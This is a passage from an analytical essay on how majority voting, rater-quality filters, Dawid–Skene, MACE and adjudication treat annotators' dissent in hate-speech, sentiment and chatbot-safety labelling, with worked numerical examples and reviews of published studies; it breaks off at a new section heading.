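Researchers can't directly see the standards real raters apply, but they can count how often each rater disagrees with the majority. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) did this for eight yes-or-no tasks in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*. Six tasks came from a dataset of emotions, where 82 raters marked whether a text expressed anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise. The other two were hate speech, with 18 raters, and sentiment, where 1,481 raters judged whether a text was positive or negative.

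For each rater, Prabhakaran and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa between that person's labels and the majority labels. If the majority labels represented all raters about equally well, the raters' scores would be close together. They mostly were for joy, but 27 of the 82 raters scored below 0.3 for disgust, and more than 450 of the 1,481 raters had very low agreement for sentiment.

Some of this spread must be chance, because the average sentiment rater judged only 40 texts, too few for a precise kappa. Each text had about four ratings, and a rater's own vote counted toward the majority, which makes agreement look higher than it would against the other raters' votes alone. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can come from careless work or a misunderstood task. Their figures show that the majority label represents some raters much better than others, but not how many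 of the poorly represented raters held a different standard.

They also used the sentiment data, which include the raters' race, gender and politics, to check whether some social groups are outvoted more often than others. White raters had an average kappa of 0.42 with the majority, and Black raters had 0.37. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03) but small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen White rater would agree with the majority more than a randomly chosen Black rater about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

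Even this result needs caution, because the reported test has 2,387 degrees of freedom. That number should be slightly lower than the number of raters, but the dataset has only 1,481. Either the number was misreported or the analysis counted some people more than once, and double counting would make the difference look more certain than it is.

Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women, or among political moderates (who averaged 0.42), conservatives (0.40) and liberals (0.38). The analysis left out groups with fewer than 50 raters, including Middle Eastern raters (two) and non-binary raters (one), so it can't show how the smallest minorities fared.

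### Recent evidence on who loses

Many hate speech datasets don't describe their raters, so we can't tell whose judgments a majority vote drops. Wang and colleagues reviewed 135 datasets and found raters' sexual orientation mentioned in only six, though gay people are a frequent target of hate speech.

HateXplain has no demographic data either, but its raters highlighted the words that justified their labels. Muhumuza and colleagues used these highlights to check whether raters who split between "hate speech" and "offensive" had read the post differently. For each pair of raters, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number at least one had highlighted. The overlap averaged 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Raters who had misread a post should have highlighted different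 words. The test is limited, because almost anyone would highlight a slur, including a rater who then chose the wrong label by mistake. Still, the result fits a difference in thresholds better than it fits inattentive reading. It can't show whether the outvoted raters had anything else in common.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, used much richer data, the DICES-350 dataset, in which 123 people of known age, gender, education and race each judged the same 350 chatbot conversations for safety. For each demographic group, the researchers fitted a model that predicts the group's majority verdict using simple rules about what a conversation contains. They then compared each group's rules with rules learned from the overall majority.

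In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat and surrounded by an ice wall. The chatbot responded warmly, talked about the wonders of nature and asked, "Have you seen Mount Everest?" Millennial raters tended to consider this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, college-educated raters objected to a chatbot that suggested tea for a cough, but raters with a high school education or less did not.

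Most groups had their own rules for identifying conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. These rules explained less of the disagreement for women, White raters, Generation Z and people with a college degree. Each was the largest group in its category, and their rules were closer to those of the overall majority. This pattern is expected from a majority vote, which favours the view with the most supporters.

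However, the method can't detect outvoted groups that found the majority too strict. Every rule is a reason to call a conversation unsafe, and Oesterling and colleagues counted only conversations that a group judged more harshly than the majority did. Even two groups drawn at random would disagree on some conversations, so the number of disagreements doesn't by itself measure a difference in values.

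Some of the dissent came from confusion about the task, not from values. Raters were asked to judge the chatbot's reply, but some marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something harmful, even when the reply was fine. Oesterling and colleagues treat this as a misunderstanding of the instructions. If it were more common in one group than another, that group could appear to have a different idea of safety. The researchers don't claim that demographic identity causes anyone's ratings.

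One proposal to protect outvoted groups is to add each underrepresented group's extra rules to the majority's model, so that it flags whatever any of these groups considers harmful. Each group could then add restrictions but not remove any. A developer worried about missing harm might accept that, but it wouldn't help a minority that thinks the chatbot refuses too much.

### Is the default Western, White and male?

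In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir and colleagues make the much stronger claim that majority voting typically defaults to a "Western, White, male perspective" because the largest demographic group outvotes the rest. They cite two works for this, one of which, *NLPositionality* by Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023), supports part of the claim and contradicts another part.

Santy and colleagues recruited 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries through a website that runs online experiments. The volunteers judged 300 everyday actions from Social Chemistry, a dataset about what is socially acceptable, and 300 statements from Dynahate, a hate speech dataset. The researchers correlated each group's average answers with the datasets' existing labels. A correlation of 1 would mean a group's averages rose and fell exactly in line with the labels.

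| Volunteers | Social Chemistry | Dynahate |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Asian | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Black | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Latino | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Men | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Women | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| From English-speaking countries | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| From Protestant Europe | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| From Confucian countries | 0.75 | 0.47 |

"White" fits these results, since White volunteers matched the labels best of the racial groups in the table. "Western" fits less well, because people from Confucian countries matched both datasets better than people from Protestant Europe did, though the Confucian figure for Dynahate rests on only 154 ratings. "English-speaking" would be more accurate than "Western". The results don't support "male", because men and women matched the labels about equally well. Non-binary people matched both datasets less well than men or women did.

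The racial gaps may also be smaller than they appear. White volunteers supplied about ten ratings for each Social Chemistry item and Black volunteers fewer than two. An average of ten ratings is less noisy than an average of two, so it would correlate better with the labels even if both groups held the same views. Men and women each supplied about fourteen ratings per item, so the comparison between them is more reliable.

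Equal overall correlations can hide differences on particular items. One Social Chemistry item concerned telling a woman what to do. On average, the women rated this as bad and the men as okay, so the majority label could depend on how many of each voted.

More importantly, Santy and colleagues compared people's judgments with finished labels and did not test what voting contributed. The original raters of both datasets were mostly White women, and Santy and colleagues found that labels tend to match the people who produced them. The skew could therefore have entered when the projects recruited their raters, before any vote. Munir and colleagues also cite other studies for the claim that crowd labels increasingly come from men. If so, that too is a recruitment problem. Majority voting does not inherently favour men, and in a pool of mostly women it would favour women wherever the sexes disagreed.

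If the group a comment attacks makes up a small part of the rater pool, its members can be outvoted on the comments that concern them most, even when their overall agreement with the majority is close to everyone else's. Munir and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sachdeva and colleagues, which found that raters are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. In an example from *NLPositionality*, Asian, Black and Latino volunteers rated "Justice for yellow man lol" as hate speech, while White volunteers were on average unsure.

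### Where voting works

Projects can still use majority voting on questions of fact, where Coyne also accepts that a majority label can be defensible. To keep the raters' judgments independent, a project should not show them each other's answers or an automatic classifier's prediction before they answer.

Voting is also easy to carry out and check. It needs no expert and no model of the raters' reliability. Anyone who has the individual ratings can recompute every label, which isn't possible with an adjudicator's decisions. But readers have those ratings only if the project publishes them, as Prabhakaran and colleagues urge, preferably without names.

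Somebody may have to decide on contested items too. A platform must either remove the comment about religious teachers or leave it up, and knowing that 60% of raters found it hateful doesn't settle which. The platform could let its own staff choose, or it could let the majority of raters decide.

### When a majority may settle a question of values

The democratic argument for majority rule doesn't depend on there being a correct answer. People who disagree about what should count as hateful still have to live under one rule, and a vote gives each of them an equal say in it. With an odd number of voters and two options, a simple majority is also the only threshold that favours neither option. If two votes out of five are enough for "hateful", then "not hateful" needs four to win.

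Coyne notes that many people think majority rule gives even the losers a reason to accept the result, though some philosophers are sceptical. As in his argument about authority, that reason is stronger when the losers have other chances to win.

Whether a labelling project meets this condition depends on how often the same raters are in the minority. Suppose raters disagree about three things: whether contempt without a threat is hateful, whether a joke can be, and whether quoting a slur is. On each question, 70% take one side and 30% the other. If dissent on one question is unrelated to dissent on the others, only 2.7% of raters (0.3³) will be in the minority on all three, so nearly everyone will win at least one vote. If the same 30% dissent every time, they will lose all three votes and the other 70% will never lose, even though the split on each question is the same as before.

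The two-standards example is the bad case because the same raters lose almost every time. With 101 raters per item, B's supporters would expect to win fewer than one contested item in a thousand. They make up 30% of the pool but have almost no influence on the labels, because each label goes to the larger side. If the project has kept the raters' ID numbers, it can check for this by counting how often each rater loses on contested items. Prabhakaran and colleagues' analysis is a rough version of that check, and the third of sentiment raters who seldom matched the majority may include some who consistently hold a minority view as well as some who were careless.

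Raters also lack some of the protections that voters have. People who lose an election can campaign and try again a few years later, but outvoted raters usually never learn that they lost. Munir and colleagues object that projects treat the resulting labels as fixed facts even after social norms have changed. Most of the people whose comments the classifier will label had no vote, which is why Coyne demands a representative sample.

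Even a representative sample of raters will contain a minority that always loses the vote if the public contains one. Coyne thinks a project may then have grounds to give that minority's ratings extra weight. The project would have to decide which minorities qualify and how much weight each should get, and it could no longer defend its labels by saying that every rater's vote counted the same.

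## How rater-quality checks count dissent as inaccuracy

Labelling projects commonly measure a rater's accuracy as the share of their answers that match the final labels. A project may stop giving work to raters with low scores, and may delete everything they have submitted. When a rater is outvoted on a contested item, their disagreement with the final label therefore lowers their accuracy score.

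Consider again the pool in which 70% of raters hold standard A (contempt for a group is hateful), 30% hold standard B (only slurs and threats are), and everyone misapplies their own standard 10% of the time. Suppose that 20% of the comments are contested and that the labels follow A, as majority labels nearly always do when each comment has many ratings. An A rater matches the label unless he slips, so his accuracy is 90%. A B rater also scores 90% on the uncontested comments, but on a contested one she matches the label only when she misapplies her own standard. Her accuracy is

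0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

If the project removes everyone below 75% and has enough ratings to measure accuracy precisely, it removes every B rater. An A rater who slips on 24% of comments scores 76% and stays, though he makes more than twice as many mistakes as any B rater. On a short test of 50 comments, ten of them contested, about 58% of B raters would fall below the cut-off, compared with about one A rater in a thousand.

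Agreement then rises. Before the removal, two randomly chosen raters agree on 82% of uncontested comments (0.9² + 0.1²) but only 55% of contested ones, or about 77% overall. Afterwards, they agree on 82% of all comments. The team could report this as better data, although the remaining raters make mistakes as often as before. *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy et al., 2013) points out that dropping raters with low agreement always raises the overall figure, however good the dropped raters' work was. The procedure also has no natural stopping point, because a team could keep removing the biggest outlier until only one rater was left.

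Deleting raters also changes the soft labels. In the full pool, 66% of ratings on a contested comment are "hateful". Without the B raters, the share is 90%, and the remaining 10% are all slips. Keeping the individual ratings doesn't preserve the disagreement if the project has already dropped the raters who disagreed.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Scoring raters against majority labels can also produce errors on factual questions. If two careless raters outvote a careful one, the majority label is wrong and the careful rater's correct answer counts as a mistake. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way around this problem for patient records, where nobody knows the true answer. They assumed that every item has a hidden true label and that every rater has an error table, which lists how often the rater gives each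 answer for each true label. They also assumed that, among items with the same true label, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

Neither the labels nor the tables are known at the start, so the method alternates between them:

1. Guess the true label of each item, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and count how often each rater gave each answer, which produces the error tables.
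3. Use the tables to recalculate how probable each possible label is for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, weighting the counts by the new probabilities, until the numbers stop changing.

For an item with ratings r₁, r₂ and so on, step 3 uses the formula

P(true label is c) ∝ π_c × e₁(c, r₁) × e₂(c, r₂) × …

Here π_c is the share of all items with label c, and e₁(c, r₁) is the entry in the first rater's table for answering r₁ when the truth is c. The products for all possible labels are then scaled to add up to 1.

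Zhao's university lecture *Modeling Annotator Reliability and Label Noise* (2026) works through a sentence that one rater calls positive and two call negative. The rater who chose "positive" is an expert and gives that answer for 92% of positive sentences and 4% of negative ones. Of the other two, one overuses "negative" and one picks at random. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.45 × 0.92 × 0.50 × 0.33 = 0.068 for positive, 0.003 for negative and 0.002 for neutral. The sentence therefore has about a 93% probability of being positive, despite the two-to-one vote for negative. The method estimates each rater's probabilities from the pattern of answers over the whole set, so nobody had to identify the expert.

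This is an advantage when a true label exists. In Zhao's simulation of 80 sentences, majority voting got 71.2% right and Dawid–Skene 78.8%. The gain shrank to about one percentage point when a decent rater replaced the random one, and grew to 12 points when the replacement usually gave wrong answers. These figures should be read as an illustration, because the simulation generated its errors the way the Dawid–Skene model assumes and the reported results are inconsistent. Zhao counts 12 sentences on which the two methods differed, with Dawid–Skene right on eight and majority voting on four. That is a net gain of four sentences, but the accuracy figures imply six.

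### Steady dissent in an error table

On contested items, the same procedure counts a difference in standards as rater error. Suppose three raters apply standard A and two apply standard B to the same six comments, and none of them makes a mistake.

| Comments | Three A raters | Two B raters | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two threats | Hateful | Hateful | Hateful |
| Two with contempt but no threat | Hateful | Not hateful | Hateful |
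| Two harmless remarks | Not hateful | Not hateful | Not hateful |

The first guess is the majority label, which makes four comments hateful. In step 2, the A raters have made no errors, while each B rater has missed two hateful comments out of four. Step 3 then recalculates a comment that expresses contempt without a threat. The product for "hateful" is 4/6 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.17. The product for "not hateful" is zero, because by their tables the A raters never call a harmless comment hateful. A three-to-two split has become a certainty, and the next round only repeats it. (Working programs add a small number to the counts to avoid exact zeros.)

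When raters make slips, the result is less absolute, but it can overturn a vote that B's supporters have won. Suppose 40% of the comments are hateful under both standards, 40% are harmless under both, and 20% are contested. A project collects many ratings per comment, so the estimated labels settle on A's answers. The table for a B rater then shows her missing 37% of "truly hateful" comments, compared with 10% for an A rater. The two do equally well on harmless comments.

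The project now uses these tables on the comment about religious teachers, which only five people rate. Two A raters say it is hateful and three B raters say it isn't. Majority voting would store "not hateful". Dawid–Skene gives

hateful: 0.6 × 0.9² × 0.367³ ≈ 0.024

not hateful: 0.4 × 0.1² × 0.9³ ≈ 0.003

so the comment is hateful with a probability of 89%. Two and a half B raters saying "not hateful" would be needed to balance one A rater saying "hateful". Majority voting with five raters at least let B's answer through on 22% of contested comments. Here, some of those labels go to A as well, because B raters have disagreed with A on other comments.

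The model can even reverse a rater's votes instead of just discounting them. Suppose every comparison is between a brief chatbot answer and a detailed one, 70% of raters prefer detail and 30% prefer brevity, and each rater picks the other answer by mistake 10% of the time. The raters who prefer brevity then pick the "wrong" answer 90% of the time, and their tables record that. The model therefore treats their votes for the brief answer as strong evidence that the detailed one is better. If three of these raters choose the brief answer and two raters who prefer detail choose the detailed one, the model gives odds of 9⁵, or 59,049 to 1, in favour of detail.

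The same reversal would be right for a rater who had misread the key and swapped 1 and 2 throughout, because it would recover the information in her answers. This mistake produces the same error table as a steady preference for brevity, so no one can tell from the table which of the two produced it.

Dawid–Skene assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed, but B raters depart from A's labels on the same comments. In the example, two B raters agree with each other 82% of the time, while a B rater and an A rater agree about 69% of the time. Two careless A raters who each mislabel 24% of comments would agree only about 64% of the time. A team that finds low scorers agreeing with each other more than with everyone else should suspect a second standard, or several people choosing the same label regardless of the comment.

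### MACE and trustworthiness scores

MACE, which Hovy and colleagues released in 2013, varies this idea by giving each rater a single trustworthiness score, θ. In the model, a rater copies the true label with probability θ. Otherwise the rater is "spamming", which means answering from a fixed personal habit without regard to the item. Hovy and colleagues knew that raters who try can still be wrong, but they kept the model simple to focus on labels unrelated to the truth.

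On three language tasks with expert answers, the scores from MACE's better version had correlations of 0.90 or 0.91 with raters' actual accuracy. Each rater's average kappa with the others had lower correlations of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.13. MACE's advantage over majority voting in choosing labels was smaller. In one task, MACE labeled 93% of items correctly, compared with 90% for majority voting, and in the other two the difference was a percentage point or less.

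MACE has no category for a rater who reads carefully but applies a different standard. With the tables above, an A rater's θ would be 0.80 and a B rater's 0.53, so the model would count almost half of the B rater's answers as spam. Hovy and colleagues stress that MACE weights raters without discarding any. But other projects have used its scores to exclude people, and even weighting moves the label towards the majority's standard.

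### Test questions and recruitment by agreement

Many teams use simpler checks, such as test questions, which are items with answers the team has already fixed, mixed in with the ordinary work. Test questions work well if the answers aren't in dispute. If the items are contested, the results measure whether raters share the team's standard, not how carefully they work. That is suitable when the team hired the raters to apply its own judgment to more items.

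The problem showed up early in preference data. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers sent Scale AI, a data-labelling company, instructions and about 100 example comparisons of their own. They noted that their questions had no unambiguous right answer and that low agreement made quality control harder for Scale.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) defined a rater's accuracy as the share of choices that matched the researchers'. On one set of comparisons, raters chose the same summary as a researcher 77% of the time, while two researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time (±4 points). Many of the researchers could have failed a screening test with a 75% cut-off. Excluding the raters who agreed least did not help.

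*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI recruited raters for InstructGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked chatbot responses, and the researchers compared the results with their own, using 75% agreement on each task as a soft cut-off. They also graded answers to delicate prompts and asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge. The final choice was subjective.

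OpenAI's stated aim in screening raters was to find people who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. But "sensitive" text included anything political or judgemental that could provoke strong negative feelings, and people can disagree about what qualifies without being careless. The screened raters later agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a second group, hired from the same suppliers without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. OpenAI didn't assign candidates to the groups at random, so this doesn't show that screening lowered agreement, but it does show that raters could reach high agreement without it.

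In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic spot-checked raters' writing instead of filtering raters on agreement. They guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the chatbot would also judge its answers well. They reviewed the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who produced about 80% of the data, and kept a list of those they wanted to continue with. They banned a few for very poor work but otherwise let raters apply their own ideas of helpful and harmful.

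Bai and colleagues later found that raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers about 63% of the time, which they called poor; chance would give 50%. Like a low kappa, this figure doesn't show why people disagreed. Under a rule that judged raters by their writing, a rater who dissented would have kept her job if she wrote well. Such a rule can still exclude some groups, such as people with less schooling.

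*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, lists agreement with other raters and agreement with experts as the two standard criteria for screening raters. For *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), researchers recruited people to judge debates between language models about questions with known answers, then removed those who gave poor explanations and the quarter who agreed least with the consensus. Ranking the workers by accuracy afterwards produced nearly the same order, so agreement was a good stand-in for accuracy on that task. In the two-standards pool, though, the quarter who agreed least would be almost all B raters.

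The OpenAI and Anthropic rules are more than four years old, so they aren't reliable evidence of how either company chooses raters today. More recent evidence covers published research. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers gave some information on recruitment for about 90% of the tasks, but released guidelines for only 34% and gave any information on rater training for only 19%. They also often left out agreement values and how the team settled disagreements. They described model-evaluation tasks in less detail than dataset-building tasks.

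Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that researchers may have used practices their papers don't describe. They also chose papers by keywords related to human labelling, which may make reporting look better than it is. A high agreement score in those papers could come from clear questions, careful raters, or a filter that removed dissenters beforehand.

### Why projects screen at all

Hovy and colleagues describe paid raters who answer quickly to earn more, often by choosing the first option every time, and note that several of them can outvote the honest raters. Quality checks marked 19 of the 123 raters as spammers in DICES-350, the collection of safety ratings that Oesterling and colleagues analysed, and 40 of 207 in a survey of Amazon Mechanical Turk workers.

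A project designed to preserve disagreement needs to screen its raters as much as any other. Raters who click "not hateful" without reading would inflate the apparent support for standard B, and a soft label would count their clicks as real judgments.

Dissenting ratings include both considered judgments and careless errors. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard, 2024), an expert examined 100 disputed posts from a dataset on sexism and judged whether the minority rating had a reasonable justification. In 69% of cases it did. Many of these disputes concerned compliments, such as a post comparing women to delicate flowers, or gendered slurs used casually. The 69% figure may overstate how much of the dissent was considered, because the expert may have thought of justifications that the raters didn't have in mind. But even if a third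 of the dissent is noise, a filter that removes all dissent on this kind of material discards more considered ratings than careless ones.

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested how well common filters distinguish dissent from inaccuracy. They ranked the raters in DICES-350 and the Mechanical Turk survey by MACE's trustworthiness score, by average kappa, and by the worker score from CrowdTruth, the method that grew out of Aroyo and Welty's work. They then removed the lowest-ranked raters step by step and checked which raters had been removed.

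On the survey, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone. On DICES-350, MACE and kappa did a little better than keeping everyone, and worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of raters. CrowdTruth quickly did worse than keeping everyone, and it narrowed the range of opinion most. Removing more than about 5% of raters with any method moved the average ratings away from those of the genuine raters. An earlier study of toxicity ratings, *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* (2019), found CrowdTruth sound for removing spammers when there were two labels, but its threshold had to be set by hand for the data.

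Real spammers' behavior is part of the explanation. The filters worked well against simulated spammers who answered at random, but much worse against those who always gave the most common answer. Most real spammers gave answers that looked like anyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. Someone who always gives the most common answer often agrees with other raters, so a thoughtful dissenter can look worse than a spammer.

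Fleisig and colleagues had only two datasets, and other people had decided which raters were spammers, partly from the labels themselves. Some of those decisions may be wrong. Fleisig and colleagues' advice to remove very few raters based on labels alone is still sensible, but a project that removes only 5% this way would need other evidence to find the rest if 15% of its raters cheat.

### Checks that don't depend on the rater's standard

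A better test of whether raters are careful uses only questions that have the same answer under every standard. These can include attention checks that specify which button to press, and test questions about an explicit death threat or a remark about the weather. Showing a rater the same item twice measures her consistency without comparing her with anyone else.

An example shows how much the choice of check matters. Suppose 80% of the comments are harmless under both standards, 20% are contested, and the labels follow A. Half the test questions are plain threats and half are harmless remarks.

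| Rater | Matches the labels | Correct on test questions | Repeats own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful A rater (10% slips) | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Careful B rater (10% slips) | 74% | 90% | 82% |
| Careless A rater (24% slips) | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| Always clicks "not hateful" | 80% | 50% | 100% |

A 75% cut-off on the first column removes only the careful B rater, while the clicker, who never reads a comment, passes easily. On the test questions, A and B raters score the same, and an 80% cut-off removes the careless rater and the clicker. The repetition check identifies the careless rater but gives the clicker a perfect score, so a project needs more than one check.

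Response times help identify raters who click without reading, since nobody can read a long comment in half a second. Fleisig and colleagues recommend combining such records with test questions. But honest people sometimes fail attention checks, and a practised rater may be quick. A low score on one check is a reason to look at the person's work, or to ask for a written reason, before deleting any of their ratings.

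Two checks that seem neutral can reintroduce the majority's standard. Fleisig and colleagues suggest using a worker's past acceptance rate, but if earlier projects rejected B raters for disagreeing, the new project inherits those rejections. Test questions can have the same bias if a team chooses comments on which all its pilot raters agreed. If the pilot used five A raters, they may well have agreed that the comment about religious teachers was hateful, and every B rater who answers carefully will then fail that question.

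Projects can correct such mistakes only if they keep the ratings they reject. Of the 22 datasets Fleisig and colleagues considered, only two still contained the full ratings and identified the suspected spammers. A team can exclude suspected spammers' ratings from its own labels and still publish them, marked with the reason for exclusion, so that later users can check whether a rater was careless or merely disagreed.

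## Adjudication under written guidelines

Adjudication lets one careful rater prevail over several careless ones, which a majority vote doesn't allow. But the adjudicator, or whoever wrote the guidelines, can also overrule every rater on a question of values.

### Forms of adjudication

In the simplest form of adjudication, another person breaks the tie. For *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two research assistants counted the arguments in fifty legal texts written by language models and agreed on only one text. The first author then picked one of the two counts for each text as the gold label, without proposing a third. This keeps the tie-breaker's own opinion out, but it can't help when both raters are wrong. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims about peer reviews, allows a third answer. Two language models label each claim, and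 a human arbiter settles their disagreements without knowing which model gave which label. The arbiter rejected both labels in about a tenth of disputes.

Some teams have an expert decide, and others have the raters discuss the item until they agree. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) lists datasets of online abuse that use each method, and one that combines them in a group discussion led by experts. A team can also amend the guideline and have raters label the item again. This takes longest, but the amended guideline also covers similar items.

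### How a reclaimed slur becomes a guideline violation

Suppose a gay man posts a photo of his friends with a caption affectionately calling them an old slur for gay people. Five raters judge whether the post is offensive. Four say it is. The fifth, who is gay, says it isn't, because he and his friends have reclaimed the word and use it the same way. Under the project's guidelines, slurs always count as offensive, whoever uses them.

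The adjudicator compares the post with the guidelines, stores the label "offensive" and logs the fifth rating as a guideline violation. A supervisor sends the rater the rule again with some worked examples, and the rater marks a similar post in the next batch "offensive". Agreement rises from six of the ten pairs of raters on the first post to all ten on the second. The project's records now show a mistake, a correction and an improvement in quality. The rater still thinks the word is harmless among friends, but the data no longer reflect this view.

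The adjudicator did the job properly. If the company hired its raters to apply its policy, which Coyne calls extension, the rating was wrong. The labels become misleading when somebody later uses them as evidence of what people find offensive. A researcher who opened the second batch would find a gay rater agreeing with everyone else that the caption was offensive.

The company could have written a different rule. *HateCheck* (2020), a collection of test cases for hate speech classifiers, puts reclaimed slurs in their own category. Its developers asked acquaintances from the relevant groups whether the examples were realistic, and the acquaintances said they all were.

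Consulting the targeted group won't always produce one answer. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited raters through networks for Black, queer and women AI researchers, and asked them to judge posts containing a slur against their own group. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.06 for the slur against Black people, 0.15 for the one against gay people and 0.21 for the one against women. Only 21 raters finished, and many posts gave no clue about who wrote them, so some of the disagreement probably came from missing context. But raters agreed only slightly more on whether to report a post as hate speech when they assumed that the author belonged to the group (0.18) than when they assumed the opposite (0.15). A gay adjudicator might understand the caption better than a straight one, but would still be choosing among views that gay people hold.

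### Slips, unclear rules and values

The log entry "guideline violation" could describe three different events. If the gay rater had looked only at the photo and missed the caption, the adjudicator would have corrected a slip, and the rater would presumably have accepted the correction once somebody pointed out the word.

If the guidelines had banned "slurs used as insults" without mentioning affectionate use, the raters could have disagreed about what the rule covered, and the adjudicator would have had to clarify it. Neither side would have broken the guidelines before that ruling, so it would be unfair to lower the overruled rater's accuracy score for failing to predict it. The team should add the ruling to the guidelines and check earlier items that it affects.

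In the example, however, the rater read the caption and the rule covered it. He rejected the standard itself, so more careful reading would not have changed his mind. The adjudicator enforced the guideline author's answer to a value question.

*Judgment Sieve* (2023) makes a related distinction between ambiguity, which extra context can reduce, and disagreement between people's judgments, for which it discusses anchoring examples and deliberation. These remedies for disagreement need care on value questions, because a rater who gives the desired answer after seeing ten examples may have changed his mind or learned what the company wants.

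### Prescriptive and descriptive guidelines

Röttger and colleagues distinguish guidelines by whose view raters should record. Under descriptive guidelines, raters give their own views, so the dataset works like a detailed survey. Under prescriptive guidelines, they all apply one specified view, even when they disagree with it. A company training a classifier to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive guidelines, while a researcher studying how opinions about hate differ needs descriptive ones. An adjudicator who overruled raters in the researcher's dataset would erase the differences being studied.

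Röttger and colleagues argue that most projects have chosen neither, and end up with labels that mix the guideline's standard with the raters' own. To test how much the choice matters, they randomly assigned 60 UK crowd workers to three groups of 20. All three groups labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. They deliberately used difficult tweets, each of which had split three earlier raters two to one.

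| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Do you personally feel the post is hateful? | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Does the post meet the criteria for hate speech? | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Agreement of 73.9% is about what a split of 17 to 3 on every tweet would produce. Raters with the detailed guidelines agreed more than they would have with a split of 19 to 1 on every tweet. The control group agreed no more than the descriptive group, so a short definition and a question about criteria weren't enough to make raters apply a common standard.

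Because the assignment was random, the prescriptive group's private opinions were probably about as divided as the descriptive group's. A kappa of 0.78 doesn't show this division because, under prescriptive guidelines, kappa measures how consistently raters apply the rules. It can be high even if many of them think the rules are wrong.

Detailed guidelines don't remove personal judgment either. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that guidelines always have gaps, and that biases can persist even where the rules are explicit. They also warn that whoever chooses the standard may disregard minority beliefs if marginalised people have no part in writing it. In the example, the people who wrote the guidelines had decided against the gay rater's view before he saw any posts.

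### What an expert does with minority judgments

An expert could in principle keep a good minority judgment that a vote would discard. Pandya and colleagues examined how often this happened in EDOS, a collection of posts from Gab and Reddit labelled for sexism. Three raters judged each post, and an expert settled disagreements. The researchers compared the expert's labels with the majority label and with the "minority label", the one the fewest raters chose.

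When raters judged whether a post was sexist at all, the majority label matched the expert's on 96.6% of posts and the minority label matched it on 85.1%. If the expert never changed a unanimous label, the expert rejected either the majority or the minority label on every disputed post. The two mismatch rates, 3.4% and 14.9%, therefore add up to the share of disputed posts, 18.3%. By this rough estimate, the expert sided with the lone dissenter on 3.4/18.3 of disputed posts, or a little under one in five.

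Raters also sorted sexist posts into 11 types, and the majority label matched the expert's label 84.4% of the time. Pandya and colleagues regard five of the types as serious but easy to overlook: threats, dehumanisation, backhanded compliments, condescending advice and support for mistreating individual women. These five made up 26.1% of the minority labels, 10.9% of the majority labels and 12.0% of the expert's labels. The expert kept slightly more of them than a majority vote would have, but most of the gap between the minority and majority labels remained.

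Part of that difference arises because a type that raters seldom choose will usually have only one supporter, whether that person noticed something subtle or clicked the wrong option. Still, an expert who reviewed 100 disputed posts from EDOS found a reasonable justification for 76% of the disagreements.

Most of these justified disagreements arose because several types fitted the same post. In one post, the author joked that a woman had driven at full speed into a garage door, so women must be good at stunt work. The majority label was "descriptive attack" and the minority label was "backhanded compliment". Both seem right, but the dataset allowed only one. The team could have avoided such disputes, without deciding whose values were better, by letting raters choose two types.

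Pandya and colleagues conclude that an expert is more sensitive to sexism than a majority and labels more posts sexist. In their test data, however, the expert labelled slightly fewer posts sexist (24.3%) than the majority did (24.4%). The concern that expert labels carry one person's biases is better founded, since another expert might have settled the same disputes differently.

### What discussion can resolve

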